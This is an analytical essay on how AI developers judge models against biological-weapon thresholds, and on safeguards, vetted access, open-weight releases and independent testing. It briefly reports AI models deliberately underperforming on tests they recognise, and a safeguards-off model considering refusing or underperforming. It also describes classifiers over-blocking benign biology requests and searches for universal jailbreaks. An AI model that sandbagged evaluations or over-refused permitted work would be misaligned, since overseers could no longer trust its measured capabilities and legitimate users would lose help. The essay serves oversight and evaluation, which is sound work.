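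The division is not exact. OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that could produce a known, regulated threat using laboratory equipment with no human involved. Google divides its levels by scale of harm instead of novelty. Both of its levels concern people with low to medium resources, so a model that helped only a well-funded team of experts design something new might reach neither.

Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI's is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI. These fixed baselines avoid the problem that ordinary web search now includes AI, but a study today cannot recruit a comparison group from 2021. Anthropic's CB-2 refers to the expertise that is "currently" the main barrier, so its meaning could shift as other barriers rise or fall.

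### Help or substitution?

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to be simpler and broader. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 report on its models' risks, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the new version counts only one route to a novel weapon, in which the model substitutes for scarce human expertise. Anthropic was already using this version in June, when it assessed Mythos 5. Mowshowitz considers this route a reasonable main scenario but worries about excluding the others.

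Suppose a well-funded team has a 2% chance of developing a novel weapon on its own, a 6% chance with a model and a 20% chance with a world-leading specialist. The model triples the team's chances, so it would cross a threshold based on significant help. It would not cross CB-2, because it cannot substitute for the specialist.

Anthropic's findings about Mythos 5 resemble this example. Anthropic thinks the model can probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Whether these findings would cross OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on whether to "enable an expert" means to make a project possible or only easier. "Below CB-2" and "below Critical" are therefore not equivalent.

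There is a reasonable case for the narrower wording, because almost any good research assistant helps an expert, and a threshold that counted all help might apply to a tool that mostly saves reading time. But a threshold that counts only substituting for an expert misses a lot of dangerous help. An additional threshold for substantially improving an expert team's chances would cover that help.

### The verdict on Claude Mythos 5

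Anthropic found it hard to determine with full confidence whether Mythos 5 has CB-1 abilities, and decided to treat the model as having them. The automated results were mixed. Mythos 5 beat the expert baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test and exceeded Anthropic's mark on one of two long virology tasks. It narrowly missed the mark on the other task and stayed below the level of concern on a test about DNA order screening. Anthropic gave more weight to the expert exercises and to the model's general strength. Its default was to classify the model as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary.

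For CB-2, by contrast, Anthropic seems to have assumed by default that the threshold had not been crossed. It concluded that Mythos 5 fell short, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold was the crop-disease exercise, in which two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the specialists. Experts who probed the model also described it as the strongest they had evaluated. Several said independently that it did work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do.

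Anthropic also ran two automated tests with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, using unpublished data. In one, models predict which altered versions of a harmless virus shell will assemble correctly. Mythos 5 did best, and its scores stayed steady when Anthropic supplied potentially misleading training data, while the scores of several earlier models fell. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

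In the other test, models use measurements of some RNA sequences to predict the results for others and to design new sequences. Anthropic compares their scores with those of 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5's average design score was above the group's 75th percentile, and one of its eight attempts scored higher than anyone in the group.

Anthropic describes both tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators, so neither could have settled whether the threshold was crossed. A model that fails them is probably below CB-2, but one that passes could be above or below it. Every model tested from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward has exceeded the reference score on the virus-shell test, so that test no longer helps to rule models out. As models pass more of these tests, the decision depends more on expert opinion.

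Anthropic gave two main reasons for its verdict, both based on the experts' opinions. Mythos 5 was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also showed poor strategic judgement, accepting whatever framing the user supplied and sometimes carrying out plans after noticing their flaws. Anthropic added that AI systems tend to perform worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best science out of a model still takes expertise in both the subject and the model.

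These weaknesses matter less for the users CB-2 covers, because a well-resourced team can come up with its own ideas and employ people to catch bad plans. Anthropic also acknowledges that replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas", although it concludes that the model cannot replace most kinds of such expertise. The wording of CB-2 leaves open how many kinds a model has to replace. If a project needs five specialists and a team already has four, a model that can replace only the fifth is enough.

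Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work, so reviewers may have dismissed ideas that would have succeeded or admired some that would have failed. The safeguards-off version used in the expert exercises also showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use tasks, but Anthropic doubts that this significantly affected its conclusions.

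### The models that followed

Anthropic has not changed its verdict since June. In its August risk report, according to a summary on the trading platform Webull, it stopped short of saying that its models could replace the scarce expertise needed for novel weapons. It rated the risks from known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. Anthropic also judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2, based mostly on the opinions of a few experts.

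The next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's results from exercises with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages and one about rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the second. Graders estimated that it would have taken 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

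A model that does three weeks of work in two days is very useful, but less so if the resulting plan is unlikely to succeed. The 15 days aren't comparable to the 72.5 days that graders estimated in the crop-disease exercise with Mythos 5, because the tasks were different.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2, like its predecessors, had subtle but pervasive failures of judgement, such as overestimating the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the CB-2 threshold but wants to know what score would have changed that conclusion. Each new model improves modestly on the last, and Mowshowitz is not convinced that these methods will give advance warning of the one that crosses the threshold.

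Judging each model mainly against the last one risks missing gradual gains in capability. If five successive models each improve by an amount that seems too small to matter, the fifth may be far more capable than the last model that assessors evaluated afresh. Comparing each new model with one from a year or two earlier, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would make the accumulated change easier to see.

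### The verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for High biological capability from those for Critical. OpenAI determined in November that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the model probably does not belong at Critical in biology, but is not confident of this.

Some of the most direct evidence about novel threats came from the exercise described earlier, in which two pandemic specialists tried to get dangerous ideas from the model with short, open-ended prompts. Turner quotes their overall verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

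This evidence is useful but does not match the Critical threshold very well. The first part of that threshold concerns what an expert could do with the model, but the specialists were imitating a non-expert. A real expert might already have an idea and need help developing it. The exercise is more informative about whether the model would give a dangerous idea to someone who had none.

The second part of the threshold covers a model that completes the whole process without human involvement. The simulated laboratory project described earlier is relevant to this, but OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning. SecureBio found no distinct increase in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities, so the model is probably not much closer to the threshold than GPT-6 Astra was. However, this finding does not show how close GPT-6 Astra already was.

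The case for keeping Mythos 5 below CB-2 and the published case for keeping GPT-6.2 Astra below Critical both rely partly on the models' weakness at open-ended ideation. If a later model overcomes that weakness, an important reason for each classification will no longer apply. Developers should therefore test this ability often and in several ways, including with experts who bring their own ideas.

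### Why "below the threshold" is hard to prove

Showing that a model may have crossed a threshold is much easier than showing that it has not. A few worrying results are enough to suggest that it has, but to rule this out, an assessor has to consider every way someone might use the model, including with tools and prompts nobody has tried yet.

To be 95% confident that a model produces a workable dangerous idea in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes, and an expert would have to judge each one. Even then, the result would hold only for the kinds of prompt they had used. Two specialists can rule out that a model produces such ideas readily, but they can't judge enough attempts to rule out that it does so occasionally.

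Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed is even harder when a model can recognise tests, because it may deliberately underperform on them. OpenAI's framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes deliberate underperformance or a cautious upper estimate of the model's real capability. The estimate works only if testers have some idea of how much the model is underperforming.

Proving that a model has crossed a threshold is also nearly impossible, because nobody should carry out a dangerous project to find out. The evidence for many strong models is therefore unclear, and the verdict depends on what the developer assumes in such cases.

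When the evidence is uncertain, developers have tended to assume that a model has crossed the lower threshold. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use software, as High in biology while acknowledging that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the system had the relevant ability. Anthropic's default for CB-1 is the same. OpenAI has also applied this approach to an upper threshold, though not in biology. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity.

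The news site gentic.news argues that the gap between what developers can measure and what their thresholds describe biases verdicts towards "not crossed". This criticism fits CB-2 much better than CB-1. Anthropic had evidence for and against a CB-2 crossing, could not check the model's designs, and concluded that the threshold was not crossed. If it had applied the default it uses for CB-1, it might well have reached the opposite verdict from the same evidence.

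How sure a developer needs to be that a model has crossed a threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If missing a real crossing would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act as though the model had crossed the threshold once the probability reaches 10%. A developer that put the probability at 30% could truthfully report that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but would be wrong to treat the model as below it. Publishing a probability with each verdict would let readers see when this happens, since "much less clear" could mean 10% or 40%.

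Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5's advanced biological abilities even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2. The classification matters less if a developer applies safeguards anyway, but it can withdraw a voluntary precaution more easily than one its own policy requires.

gentic.news favours intermediate warning levels, which would shift the balance of evidence towards caution. A warning level could, for example, take effect when a panel of experts puts the chance of a crossing above 10%. The panel's estimates would still be subjective, but the developer would no longer need to choose between declaring a crossing and declaring that none had occurred.

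### Would a fixed score be better?

Words such as "significant" and "meaningful" leave a lot of room for interpretation. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but its High threshold doesn't quantify "meaningful" help. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's process as gathering data and then going by "vibes", but thinks it usually leads to good decisions.

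A fixed score would be a clearer threshold but could easily be wrong. Nobody knows, for example, which score on a virology exam corresponds to a real ability to cause harm. Developers might also learn to improve or avoid a particular score without changing the risk. Nor does a number guarantee consistency. Anthropic set numerical thresholds for its written trials and later made one much harder to reach.

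Google sets "alert thresholds" that are meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. These thresholds may combine test results with expert opinion. When a model reaches one, Google assesses it more closely before deciding whether it has reached the critical level. If Google decides that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold.

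Moving an alert threshold makes sense if the test turned out to be easier than expected. But a threshold that moves whenever a model reaches it provides little warning. Google could guard against this by publishing the old and new thresholds and its reasons for each change.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model separately against the tracked and critical levels for CBRN weapons. This is more informative than a single yes or no, because a model can reach the tracked level without reaching the critical one. The report also covers external testing, evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

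Developers could commit in advance to what would change their minds and still leave room for judgement. For example, Anthropic might announce that it would presume the model had crossed CB-2, unless it found strong evidence to the contrary, if independent graders scored plans from two separate exercises above 6 out of 10 for feasibility. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but readers could tell whether the next result met it.

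### Developers as their own judges

People inside each company make the final decision. At Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

The employees who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold have to reach verdicts that can be very expensive for their employer. Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating in biology requires only safeguards before release and stronger security. A Critical rating requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The incentive to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold is therefore greatest for Critical, where the evidence is also hard to interpret.

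Developers sometimes assign ratings that are inconvenient for them. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement, and it was the first model the company released with a High self-improvement rating. These ratings are some evidence of good faith, but they do not show that the biology rating is correct.

Developers can also rewrite the thresholds. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Some revision is necessary because early thresholds may describe the wrong danger or prove impossible to assess. Revision becomes a problem when a developer changes a threshold just as a model is approaching it.

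Mowshowitz expects leading developers to modify or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as though the threshold had been crossed if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below it. On this view, a threshold informs a developer's decision more than it commits the developer to a response.

Mowshowitz would prefer developers to honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will tend to find reasons for an exception. Mowshowitz accepts that developers who could never relax a rule would avoid writing strict ones, but thinks they should need much better reasons to relax one than they do now, especially when a decision is pending.

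A developer that rewords a threshold could partly address both concerns by assessing the next model against the old wording as well as the new. For Mythos 5, this would have shown whether the model was below the novel-weapons threshold under both versions or only under the narrower one.

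## How do the results affect release?

When a developer decides that a model has crossed a biological threshold, or may have, it usually releases the model anyway, with more safeguards. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, including the smallest and cheapest, and released them with safeguards adapted to each. A high rating therefore mostly changes what the developer has to show, from evidence that the model could do little harm to evidence that the safeguards work.

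### Precautionary decisions in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. These combine measures against using the model for CBRN weapons with stronger security against theft of its weights, since a thief could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 was capable enough to need these protections, although it had not established that it was. It had ruled out the need for them with every earlier model.

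OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, the agent scored higher than the other models tested but below the median score of 19 scientists (42%). On SecureBio's virology questions, it did no better than its predecessors. But on ten very difficult biology questions that required a thorough literature search, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

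Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that had its safeguards turned off. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers moving between fields. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI made its decision because its earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it. A developer that reasons this way will rarely give a later model a lower classification, so the downsides of the precaution matter.

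In 2025, safeguards probably caused most users little inconvenience. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. A year later, the company decided that blocking such a narrow set might not be enough.

### One model, two versions

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to a group of organisations working on cybersecurity and critical software. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company said wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards.

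On 9 June, Anthropic launched the next model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted for vetted users. The first vetted users were cybersecurity partners, and Anthropic planned to add a small number of biology researchers in the following weeks.

Fable 5 came with classifiers that detect requests in sensitive fields. When a request concerned biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered it instead, and the user was told. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect misuse spread over many requests that might each look harmless.

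Anthropic said it adopted much broader restrictions for Fable 5 because it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. A narrow filter would miss a skilled team that never mentions a known weapon, as the toxin projects in Anthropic's later threat report illustrate.

The design is better than a plain refusal for a student who asks a harmless question, because the student still gets a good answer. But a malicious user also gets an answer from the weaker model, unless that model's own safeguards prevent it. Suppose that, compared with internet access alone, Fable would raise someone's chance of completing a task by ten percentage points and the fallback model would raise it by four. If the classifiers catch 95% of the relevant requests, the public version adds roughly 4.3 points on average.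 Perfect classifiers would reduce this only to four. If the classifiers still caught 95% but the fallback model added six points, the average would rise to 6.2.

The choice of fallback model can therefore matter more than the last few percentage points of classifier accuracy. By August, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback with Claude Opus 5, which had helped draft a complete grant application in one case in Anthropic's threat report. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5, but its August announcement does not compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8.

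The launch announcement also gives test results for the cybersecurity safeguards, but its discussion of biology gives nothing comparable. Anthropic reports that outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests, and found none. It adds that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

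### The cost to researchers

Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but the rate among biologists could be much higher. If biologists accounted for 1% of sessions and every one of those sessions triggered a fallback, they would add only one percentage point to the overall rate, even though Fable would be useless for their work.

The restrictions also affected people who were not doing research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that they blocked users' benign requests and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The excessive blocking became a running joke.

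The loss to researchers may have been considerable. Anthropic says that its protein design experts used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design around tenfold. In one study, the model produced strong candidates for nine of 14 target proteins. Outside researchers without special access had to use Opus for such work. They could still use Fable for other work, such as general programming, but a project that combined programming with biology could trigger the classifiers at any point.

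Anthropic accepted this drawback to release the model sooner. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. This was a reasonable trade for most users, who gained a stronger model and lost little, but the drawback fell mostly on biologists.

### The August 2026 change

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, with advice from internal and external experts, then retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules.

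The change mostly helped students, healthcare professionals and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The safeguards interrupt people 85% less often, but that figure doesn't measure how much protection remains. Suppose the old classifier had produced 10,000 fallbacks, 20 of them in response to dangerous requests. With an 85% reduction, the new one would produce 1,500, whether it caught all 20 dangerous requests or only ten.

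Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It did not publish how many such requests it tested or what share the classifier missed before or after the change, so "generally" could mean 99% of the time or 85%.

The change may well have been safe. Most of the fallbacks it removed probably concerned topics such as blood tests and homework, and a classifier that better distinguishes harmless from dangerous requests can produce fewer false alarms without missing more dangerous requests. But a developer can also reduce false alarms by making a classifier less sensitive, which lets more dangerous requests through. Readers need both the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed dangerous requests to tell which happened.

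Outside testers already publish such figures. SecureBio's BioTIER test gives models benign, dual-use and high-risk biological prompts, and the best-performing models correctly refuse more than 90% of the high-risk ones. Anthropic could have published similar percentages for the old and new classifiers on the same prompts. An overall rate would be of little use to an attacker because it does not reveal which requests get through.

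The risk implied by a 90% refusal rate depends on how many answers a user needs. If a model refused each high-risk request with 90% probability, independently of the others, someone who made ten different requests would have a 65% chance of getting at least one answer and a one in ten billion chance of getting all ten. Real failures tend to occur together, so the actual chance of getting all ten is far higher.

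### Vetted access to GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI offers professional biologists a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, trained for life-science research. In May 2026, it announced access for trusted developers of biodefence tools in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. In September, according to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, it opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide and promised them each new version. A month later, in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, it offered sponsored access to eligible academic laboratories.

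The latest version, GPT-Rosalind-6, followed on 30 October. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) again lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the terms of such access for the previous version, although OpenAI may have changed them since.

For version 5.5, OpenAI assessed whether applicants had a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, proper research oversight and adequate security. Approved organisations had to restrict access to staff who needed it and guard against misuse by insiders. Users had to meet stricter requirements to get greater capability, as they would under the access tiers proposed for biological AI tools.

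OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions unless the request was malicious and would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. It also left out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its flagship models. Instead, it looked for signs of misuse and could restrict or revoke an organisation's access. This spares researchers many interruptions, but users who lose access still have the answers they already received.

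OpenAI rated both GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and the general-purpose GPT-5.5 as High in biology but gave them very different safeguards. The rating meant that both models needed strong safeguards, and the kind depended on the intended users.

A separate model has one security advantage over Anthropic's arrangement. Someone who defeats Fable's classifiers reaches the same model that vetted biologists use, whereas someone who defeats the safeguards on GPT-5.5 does not get a model with Rosalind's additional training. The advantage may be small, because the public model already had much of the relevant ability. On OpenAI's test of practical laboratory work, GPT-5.5 scored 55.8% and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2%.

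Anthropic has kept its approach for later models. It described the September pair as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards" (quoted in Laurent, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*). In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites life scientists to apply for access to advanced capabilities through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

Vetting greatly reduces the number of people who could misuse a model. Suppose 100 million people use a public model and 20,000 use a restricted one. Even if each vetted user were 100 times as likely as a public user to be able and willing to cause harm, the vetted group would contain one-fiftieth as many such people as the public group.

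Vetting is weakest against a trusted insider. The Army laboratory linked to the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, for example, would probably pass. That is a reason to keep some real-time blocking of the most dangerous requests even for vetted users, provided it rarely interrupts legitimate work.

### Why open-weight models need a different decision

Fallbacks, monitoring and vetted access depend on the model staying on servers that the developer or its partners control. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing. Safeguards on the developer's own service are therefore little help in judging the risk of releasing the weights.

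A developer also can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. By contrast, Anthropic was able to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in June 2026, when US export controls over a cybersecurity matter forced it to restrict access to them (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Underestimating a model's danger can do much more harm if people can download the model. Suppose a model proves more dangerous than its tests indicated, and the developer discovers this after two months. If the developer hosts the model, it can end the additional danger then, but if people have downloaded the model and it remains worth misusing for three years, the danger lasts 18 times as long. To keep the expected harm the same, the developer should accept only about an eighteenth of the chance of such a mistake for a downloadable model that it would accept for a hosted one.

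Open weights also have benefits. Hospitals can run a model on patient data without sending it to another company, and researchers can retrain the model, examine how it works and repeat an experiment years later with the same version. If Fable 5 redirects a virologist's requests to a weaker model, the virologist may find an open model more useful, even if it is less capable than Fable 5.

Developers often defend an open release by arguing that similar models are already available, so one more adds little risk. This is a good argument if the models are similar. But if each developer compares its model only with the best existing open one, small increases in risk can add up unnoticed, as they can between successive models from one company. The problem is more serious for open releases because they cannot be reversed.

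### How developers have assessed open-weight releases

Before releasing Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, in 2024, Meta ran a trial in which pairs of participants had six hours to write a plan for a fictional biological or chemical attack, with or without the model. Meta found no significant uplift from the model. The participants could use search and other software tools with it, but Meta did not report testing a version that it had retrained to be better at harmful tasks. The trial is therefore better evidence about the model as released than about modified versions that others could make.

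OpenAI tested the second possibility before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible at hazardous biology and gave it web access. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and was at most marginally more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

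This is a much better test for an open release, because it examines what a capable misuser might make of the model. The safety margin is less clear. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had described its existing models as on the cusp of High. It had also treated ChatGPT agent as High, although SecureBio had found that the agent performed roughly like o3 on tasks that did not depend on extensive research. A model that is "worse than o3" could therefore be only slightly below the level at which OpenAI would have required safeguards that an open-weight model cannot keep. Later users may also have better training methods and software than OpenAI's researchers had.

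Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that removing hazardous biological material from a model's training data was considerably harder to undo than ordinary refusal training. But the model could still use this information if it was supplied, for example through a search tool. Filtering may therefore be more effective against users who rely on what the model knows than against those who can find the right papers.

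Many developers of open-weight models have published little biological testing. In its 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as assistance with bioterrorism. The other four, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, have all released open-weight models, and such releases cannot be undone. Some of them may have run tests without publishing them, and their practices may have improved since.

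Outsiders can partly fill this gap, because they can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission, including after retraining it. But unless the developer gives them early access, they can start only once the model is public, which is too late to affect that release, though their results may inform the next one.

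## Who checks the developers' assessments?

An outside organisation needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before release, and the developer decides which versions it may use and for how long. For example, SecureBio assessed GPT-6.2 Astra over a few weeks and found a weakness in the model's safeguards, which OpenAI corrected before release.

### Three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio had access to the model from 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on Friday 13 November. OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. SecureBio had more time than in April, when it had access to GPT-5.5 for only a week.

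SecureBio tested one version that lacked OpenAI's biological classifiers but kept the refusals that OpenAI trains into the model. It also tested a version with neither, and others with the full safeguards that customers would get.

The first version without classifiers refused only about 2% of requests in one of SecureBio's tests of hazardous tasks, whereas earlier models tested the same way had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request from the start because the classifiers blocked them.

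Ordinary users would therefore probably never have noticed the problem. It would have mattered if someone got past the classifiers, or if OpenAI turned them off for a trusted customer. If, for example, the classifiers missed 2% of harmful requests and the model refused 90% of those, 0.2% would get through. Without the model's refusals, 2% would get through, ten times as many. The refusals would help less than this if the same trick tends to defeat both layers.

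A tester with access only to the full safeguards would have recorded a perfect refusal rate and missed the weakness.

The corrected version's perfect score is reassuring, but a developer that learns which test its model failed could fix that failure too narrowly. To reduce this risk, SecureBio gives developers overall statistics instead of results for each task, forbids them to train on its tests, and keeps some tasks entirely private so that it can compare scores on those with scores on the rest.

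The 18 days between first access and the final report left enough time for automated tests, questioning by SecureBio's own virologists and a round of corrections, but not for a laboratory trial like Active Site's. A small written trial might have been possible if participants and graders had been ready on the first day, but the model's safeguards would have changed partway through it.

The early findings were also more useful than the final report because of when they arrived. OpenAI had two and a half weeks to act on the early findings, but only one full working day between receiving the final report and releasing the model. In that day it could have postponed the launch, but it could hardly have investigated a new problem.

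SecureBio had no power to postpone anything. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats third-party evaluations as additional evidence for a "holistic judgment" that the company itself makes.

### What makes an outside test informative

SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent assessments of AI. SecureBio helped develop the standard, which comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that do these assessments. The standard covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information.

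To meet the access requirement, SecureBio asks for model versions without safety filters or safety training, and discloses which versions it received. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report.

SecureBio also chooses its own methods. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out GPT-6.2 Astra's best performance, but this does not seem to compromise the assessment, because OpenAI knows the model best and SecureBio might underestimate what it can do without that advice. It would be a problem if a developer could veto a test or insist on a weaker one.

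Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they cannot have unfavourable findings removed. SecureBio also withholds hazardous details, and says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Because SecureBio publishes its own reports, readers don't have to rely on developers' summaries of its work.

Some developers pay the costs of SecureBio's assessments, while in other cases SecureBio accepts no money. It discloses which arrangement applies and never accepts payment that depends on the results.

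Even a test that meets all these conditions may not check the developer's own results. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outside assessments that confirm a developer's claims from those that add an independent method and those that supply expertise the developer lacks. SecureBio's benchmarks mostly serve the second and third purposes. They provide separate evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities, but to find a marking error in one of OpenAI's private tests, someone would have to rerun the test or inspect its records.

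### How independent are the testers?

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules contain large loopholes. The AEF-1 checklist asks whether evaluators currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, which misses people who recently left or have a job offer. Scientific journals usually ask about the past few years as well. Bak-Coleman reports that in one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No".

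AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator, though it bars the developer from doing so and requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake. The Forum could close both gaps by adding a few sentences.

A harder problem is that the evaluator may want more work from the developer it assesses. Suppose an evaluator gets most of its work from four developers. Its fee for one assessment may not depend on the result, but a harsh report could lose it that developer's future work, which might be about a quarter of its business. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this pressure. SecureBio's decision to publish the missing refusals is evidence that it will report unwelcome findings, but outsiders cannot see what a more cautious evaluator might leave out.

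One solution is to stop developers from choosing and paying their own assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small. If each trial cost as much as Active Site's, two laboratory trials a year would cost about $4 million, which is a lot for a non-profit but very little for these companies.

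Even with pooled funding, an evaluator needs the developer to grant access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on all leading developers to host outside evaluators, give them the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, and protect them from retaliation. It also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

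Such access would let a biology evaluator follow a model through development instead of first seeing it three weeks before launch. But access does not guarantee expertise in biology, and none of the first four embedded assessors OpenAI announced in November 2026 specialises in it.

### What governments test and publish

Government institutes could avoid some conflicts of interest because they do not depend on developers for income. They may also have classified information about who is seeking biological weapons, which would help them choose realistic tests.

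The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested both capabilities and safeguards in biology. Besides the studies of novices described earlier, it began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI says AISI sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses within a few months. In an early account of its work, AISI wrote that the science was not yet developed enough for outside tests to certify a system as safe, which still seems right for biology.

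The institute publishes some of this work, but often omits details readers need to judge it, such as the number of participants in its laboratory studies with novices. AISI reported in July 2026 that an international network of government institutes had completed its first shared guidance for evaluators. That guidance advises withholding sensitive biological and chemical details, but the number of participants is not such a detail. The Canadian guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, recommends maximum transparency by default and enough information for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits.

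The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under an earlier name, it worked with the UK institute to assess Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including on biological tasks, and they published the assessments in late 2024. By November 2026, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the centre now has closer ties to the White House and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

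Some work connected with the centre still becomes public. In October, the company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark made through a partnership with the centre, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports. But DualChem covers chemistry, so it does not fill the gap in biology.

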